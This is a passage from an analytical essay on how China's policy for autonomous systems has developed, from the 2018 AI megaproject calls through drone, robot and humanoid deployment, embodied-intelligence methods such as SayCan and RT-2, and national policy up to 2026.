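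The drone targets are the easiest to check, but only the one for obstacle detection has much to do with autonomy. A stabiliser just keeps the camera steady. A car company could support "highly autonomous driving" on a test track without putting any driverless cars on the road. The ministry set no targets for the number of driverless cars, the distance they drive or the accidents they have.

It also listed vehicles, robots and drones separately, alongside translation software and smart televisions. Pan's broad category was useful for planning research, because a drone and a car may need similar methods for sensing and control. But an industry ministry has to deal with carmakers and drone makers, which sell different products under different safety rules.

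### The AI megaproject

The five directions lasted longer in research funding. The State Council had planned a "1+N" structure, in which "1" was a new AI megaproject and "N" stood for the AI work in other state programmes. The Ministry of Science and Technology opened the megaproject with its 2018 call for applications, *科技创新 2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目 2018年度项目申报指南*. The call named the five directions in its statement of aims and offered 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks, an average of about 54 million yuan each. Teams working on key technologies for major national needs had to match the state's money at least one to one.

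A consultation draft of the call, *科技创新 2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目 2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*, proposed three years of work, from 2018 to 2020. The final call allowed three to five years, so some projects could run until 2023. The longer period was more realistic for basic research, but it meant that the state could not judge much of this work by 2020, the Plan's first deadline for "important progress".

A proposed call for the first projects of 2020, *科技创新 2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, repeated the five directions and the same general aim. Only three of its 22 tasks were mainly about vehicles, groups of unmanned machines or service robots, though others touched on them. For example, one team was to use drones and robots to test neural networks modelled on the brain. The other tasks ranged from translation and online teaching to cancer diagnosis. The figures in the proposal were requirements for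 applicants, and the ministry could still change them in the final call. Published results showing whether teams met these requirements are hard to find.

The driving task was for cars that share control with a person. The officials who drafted it reasoned that driverless vehicles adapted poorly to real traffic and were not safe enough in it. They wanted a system that could recognise what the driver was doing, predict what the driver intended, and decide who should have control in an emergency. Drivers had to rate the system above 8 out of 10 for predictability and satisfaction. The draft set no minimum for the more important measures, such as how accurately the car interprets the driver's behaviour and how fast it reassigns control. Shared control is hybrid-augmented intelligence in Pan's scheme, so the only driving task did not clearly belong to his fifth direction.

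The swarm task fits that direction much better. Researchers had to design a system that could support at least 100 machines and three kinds of complex, changing task, and to test it with at least two kinds of unmanned machine. The system had to cope with strong interference and changing communication links. The proposed uses were disaster relief, environmental monitoring, regional logistics and emergency response.

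The most demanding requirement was that planning and control methods should not depend on the size of the group. If one central computer checks every pair of drones for a possible collision, it has 4,950 pairs to check with 100 drones and 19,900 with 200. If each drone instead plans around its six nearest neighbours, its workload stays the same however many others join. The group can also carry on when some radio links fail, because no drone has to hear from all the rest. However, a drone that knows only its neighbours may search an area that another has already covered.

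A team could meet the target without flying 100 drones. The draft required a design that "supports" 100 machines and a trial that included two kinds of machine, but not all 100 had to take part in the trial. Much of the evidence could therefore have come from simulation.

Simulation was the main method for service robots. Researchers were to build "digital twins", detailed computer models of robots and the rooms they work in, covering at least two types of robot and more than 100 indoor settings. The robots would practise in these models, where mistakes do no damage and a computer can run many attempts at once. The officials wanted training to become about ten times more efficient and the robots to learn at least 20 household or care tasks. Teams then had to try the robots in at least 100 places, such as residential communities, nursing homes and rehabilitation centres.

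A robot that has learned to lift a simulated cup may still fail with a real one that is wet, heavier than expected or half hidden behind a plate. The draft asked for "good" transfer from the virtual world to the real one but set no success rate for the 20 tasks in real rooms.

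## Robots, drones and vehicles since 2020

In May 2020, Wu Cheng and Zhang Tao, who helped write the 2017 Survey, made predictions that can now be checked. In their journal editorial *Intelligent unmanned systems* (Wu and Zhang, 2020), they expected robots to advance on many fronts within three to five years and drones to come into large-scale use across several industries. They thought an automated-driving system would soon complete a demonstration project. They also expected significant progress in intelligent factories, and Chinese standards in line with international ones.

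The number of robots grew as forecast. Chinese sales of industrial robots rose from 70,000 in 2015 to 302,000 in 2024, according to China Electronics News (2025), and factories made 10.5 million service robots in 2024, about a third more than the year before. Service robots include simple household machines, so their total is a poor measure of autonomy.

Drones did at least as well. China's aviation regulator counted about 2.2 million registered drones at the end of 2024 and nearly 27 million hours of flight that year. Flight hours are a better measure of work done than registrations, since a registered drone may rarely fly.

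The driving forecast was about trains, and it was safe because Beijing had already opened a fully automated metro line in 2017. Cars have been a harder test, but Baidu, which runs China's best-known driverless taxi service, reported 3.1 million rides with nobody at the wheel in the third quarter of 2025. Because passengers paid for these rides, they are stronger evidence for Pan's view of vehicles than the test mileage available in 2016.

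The forecast about standards has fared worst. Zheng Nanning (2026) wrote in *具身智能，在物理世界中成长* that standards and interface rules for robots and similar machines were still evolving.

### Humanoids sold and work done

Bionic robots now sell in the thousands, though Pan had dismissed most of them as failures in practical use. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, the most of any company. Unitree's revenue that year was nearly 1.7 billion yuan.

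Figures for humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ. Xinhua puts worldwide shipments at about 19,100, with more than 97% from China. A report described in the Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026) puts China's shipments alone at over 40,000. The two counts may define a humanoid differently. For example, only one may include robots with human-like arms on a wheeled base. Even the higher figure is small compared with industrial robot sales.

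Sales are also a poor measure of usefulness, because customers can buy a humanoid for research or a stage show. In *具身智能进入务实新阶段* (Yang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), a manager at the retailer JD.com said that robots mostly gave performances in 2025, and that a year later everyone was asking where they could work. JD.com has more than 3,600 warehouses and has opened some of its logistics work to robots, but the manager said that the robots' speed and accuracy still had to improve.

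The jobs that robots have taken on so far are fairly modest:

- In January 2025, two humanoids from the company UBTECH were in "practical training" at a warehouse of the carmaker BYD, according to People's Daily Online's *Embodied intelligence makes humanoid robots smarter* (2025). They lifted six-kilogram boxes and put them on a driverless trolley.
- The robot maker Galbot says that its robots sort medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies in more than ten cities.
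- At a robot fair in August 2026, a pair of mechanical arms with grippers sorted up to 1,816 randomly chosen parcels an hour, or about one every two seconds, without human control.
- In November 2026, seven robots served drinks to journalists for a week at an international summit in Shenzhen, as Xinhua's *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026) describes.

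The BYD warehouse fits Pan's argument rather well. The wheeled machine did the transport and the humanoids did the lifting between the tray and the trolley, while the parcel sorter did not need legs.

Robot legs have improved enormously. In 2015, the robots in DARPA's contest had trouble staying upright. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, the robot Tien Kung Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. But a running track is flat and predictable. In *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?*, Hong Liu (2026) similarly notes that the humanoids that danced on Chinese television that year did so on a stage, which is a controlled environment, and that robots still have trouble in open ones.

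In a speech reported by Wu Lilin (2026) in *2026世界机器人大会 专题*, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said that many AI models succeed at nearly 100% of attempts in a fixed setting after enough specialised training, but that the rate falls sharply when the objects or surroundings change. Wang would consider it a real breakthrough if a robot could do about 80% of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar home on spoken instructions. He hopes for this in two to three years at best and five to ten at worst.

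Drones have become effective weapons, in line with Pan's remark about unmanned combat machines. Sun Changyin and colleagues (2025) report in *具身智能自主无人系统技术* that Russia had made 1,163 attacks with Lancet drones in Ukraine by February 2024, destroying 363 targets and badly damaging 615. Wartime counts tend to be too high. The figures are also better evidence of military use than of autonomy, because a human operator usually chooses a Lancet's target.

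### From "unmanned" to "embodied"

The names for these machines also changed. Chen, Sun and Wang (2022), in *From Unmanned Systems to Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, divide the history of unmanned systems into three stages. The first two roughly correspond to the automatic and autonomous levels of the 2017 Survey's scale for drones. Machines of the third stage, which they call autonomous intelligent systems, would match or surpass people across many tasks.

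Chen and his co-authors wanted such systems to cooperate with each other, recover when a component failed or behaved oddly, and do general-purpose work. The last requirement is a much higher standard than Pan's. A driverless truck that only moves containers around a port would meet Pan's standard, but it is hardly general-purpose.

Pan had already used the term "autonomous-intelligent systems" in 2016, while the State Council had mostly preferred "unmanned". The Chinese version of the 2022 paper, *从无人系统到自主智能无人系统*, still has "unmanned" in both halves of its title.

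The term "embodied intelligence" changed the emphasis more. It refers to AI that perceives and acts through a physical body, and usually implies that the machine learns from doing so. Sun and colleagues combine the old and new terms as "embodied-intelligence autonomous unmanned systems" and regard full-size humanoids as the most representative of these.

Others use the term for nearly the same range of machines as Pan did. In a 2024 essay, Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, listed driverless vehicles, robots, drones and factories under "physical (embodied) intelligence", along with power grids and communications networks. *具身智能发展报告（2025年）* (2026), by the state research institute CAICT and Tsinghua, covers driverless vehicles, drones and boats as well as robot arms and humanoids. Pan's broad category is therefore still in use, but under a name that many people now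 associate with humanoids.

### One model for many tasks

The new name had a technical reason. The methods in the 2017 Survey generally trained a system for one task at a time, with separate software for perceiving, deciding and moving. A robot that had learned to sort bolts could not use that experience to fold towels. Sun and colleagues describe a shift towards large models that link all three functions and can work in places their designers did not plan for.

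To follow an instruction such as "bring me the blue watering can", a robot has to connect the words with something in its camera image. OpenAI's CLIP made this much easier. One of its networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, until matching pairs produced similar lists and mismatched pairs produced different ones. A robot using CLIP can compare what it sees with almost any phrase, even if nobody has specifically trained it to recognise watering cans.

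A robot must also choose what to do next. Language models contain much general knowledge about how people do things, but they may suggest a step the robot cannot carry out. Google's SayCan method therefore gives each of the robot's skills two scores. A language model rates how useful the skill would be, and a value function, like *Q* in reinforcement learning, estimates whether the robot could carry it out from its present position.

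Suppose somebody asks a robot in a hallway to wipe up spilled coffee, and the scores are as follows:

| Possible next step | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

Picking up the sponge is the more useful step, but there is no sponge in the hallway. The robot goes to the kitchen because that option has the higher product of scores, then recalculates the scores there.

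In 2023 Google's PaLM-E model converted words, images and sensor readings into the same kind of numerical units, so that a single network could process them together and choose the robot's next skill. A few months later, Google's RT-2 produced the movement commands as well. It issued only one to three commands a second, which may be enough to pick up a cup, but a two-legged robot needs a much faster controller to stay upright.

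The new methods also need a lot of data. Language models learned from text that people had already put online, but robots need records of objects being pushed, gripped and dropped. Laboratories have paid operators to guide robots through such movements, at a cost of several dollars per minute of data, according to Xinmin Evening News (2026). Dong Jing reports in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年* that Yao Maoqing of the robot maker AgiBot estimates the industry may need 100 million hours of data before robots can do common tasks with a success rate of 70–80%. Even at two dollars a minute, that would cost $12 billion. The shortage is real, though Yao also heads a company that supplies such data and so has an interest in a large estimate.

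### Does a robot need a human shape?

The shortage of training data has given supporters of humanoids a new argument, because a robot with human-like arms and hands can copy human movements more directly than a machine of another shape. Galbot's founder, Wang He, describes robot training data as a pyramid, with internet data at the bottom, records of human behaviour in the middle and data from real working sites at the top, according to Huanqiu's report on a 2026 forum in Beijing.

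The older argument is that people have built the world for human bodies. UBTECH's founder, Zhou Jian, expects humanoids to start with repetitive and complex factory work, then move into commercial spaces designed for people, and finally into homes (TMTPOST, *Humanoid Robots Will Evolve from 'Individual Intelligence' to 'Collective Intelligence'*, 2025). Zhou sells humanoids, but the argument also has support outside the industry. Wang Yaonan and colleagues (2025) recommended that China build up its humanoid industry. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which had also sponsored Pan's AI 2.0 project, funded their research.

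Both arguments are stronger for arms and hands than for legs. The data argument may not even require a human-like hand, since Xinmin Evening News describes a system that lets ordinary people record useful movements with a phone and a simple gripper. A robot with the same gripper could learn from those recordings even if it stood on wheels or a fixed post instead of legs.

Zhao Xiaoguang, a robotics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued in March 2026 that a robot needs a clever brain and dexterous limbs, but that it doesn't matter whether it looks human, according to Gasgoo's *Do Robots Need to Look Like Humans?* (2026). One of her reasons was that muscles can stop at any point, while motors can halt only at specific positions. Taken literally, this is too strong, since factory robots position their arms very precisely. But motors lack the springiness of muscle, which makes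 it harder to copy the way people move.

According to Gasgoo, specialised machines are the most efficient at a single job such as cleaning or delivery, robots with arms on a wheeled base are more versatile, and full humanoids can reach the most places but cost more and are harder to control. Several of the problems Zhao listed, including weak perception and poor performance in new situations, would affect all three types. Replacing legs with wheels would therefore make a robot cheaper and steadier but not much more intelligent.

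Zheng Nanning, who worked with Pan on AI 2.0, takes much the same view as Zhao. He wrote in August 2026 that a human shape is only one possible body for embodied intelligence, and that machines should be judged by whether they solve real problems. He considered automated driving one of the forms closest to large-scale use. In *AI does not mean the robots are coming* (Financial Times), Harding likewise expected AI to transform existing machines such as cars long before it produced androids.

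The evidence supports Pan most clearly for machines whose main job is to move. Cars and drones already carry passengers, inspect power lines and fly millions of hours without needing to resemble living things. The evidence supports him less for machines that handle objects, where human-like arms have proved useful, often on bodies that are not human-like. Pan's choice between bionic robots and intelligent machinery leaves little room for such mixtures.

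Pan also seems to have underestimated how much the two kinds of machine could help each other. *Embodied AI*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds that the country's lead in electric vehicles and its large industrial-robot sector give it an edge in embodied AI. In *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Cheung (2025) said that China led in humanoids and drones but still relied on foreign suppliers for advanced AI chips and torque sensors, which measure twisting force in a robot's joints.

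Pan's view of these developments is unclear. His public statements since 2020 about robots, vehicles or embodied intelligence are hard to find, although the book from his AI 2.0 project came out only in June 2026. Among Pan's close colleagues, Zheng has come nearest to defending Pan's position, but Zheng's remarks don't show whether Pan still holds it.

### National policy from 2021 to 2026

Chinese policy moved away from Pan's five directions fairly quickly. The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature approved in March 2021, kept "new-generation artificial intelligence" as the name of a priority field. Under that heading, however, the planners listed basic theory, specialised chips, open-source platforms, and work on subjects such as decision-making, images and language. Researchers kept Pan's term "autonomous intelligent systems" for longer. Sun Changyin and colleagues (2021)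 still named these systems as a priority for automation research in *自动化学科面临的挑战*.

In October 2023 the industry ministry issued guidance for humanoid robots alone, which went directly against Pan's preference. It wanted companies to mass-produce them by 2025 and said they could become the next disruptive product after computers, smartphones and electric cars. Companies met the production target, at least by the standards of a young industry, but humanoids are still far from being as important as smartphones.

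The government's annual work report first mentioned embodied intelligence in March 2025. That August, the State Council published its "AI Plus" opinions, which organised policy by area of use: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The opinions included intelligent robots and connected cars as products, alongside phones and computers. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, lists embodied intelligence among the industries of the future and calls for ways to increase funding and share risk.

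Officials have also been trying to fix the weakness that Unitree's founder described. The World Internet Conference (2026) reports that in Shanghai, research institutes, companies and local governments announced plans in 2026 to develop "embodied intelligent brains", because they saw the lack of good ones as the industry's bottleneck.

China regulates the use of drones and cars separately, just as the industry ministry set separate product targets for them in 2017. Four ministries launched a pilot scheme for automated cars in November 2023, and national regulations on drone flights took effect in January 2024. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two car models that can drive themselves under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over when asked.
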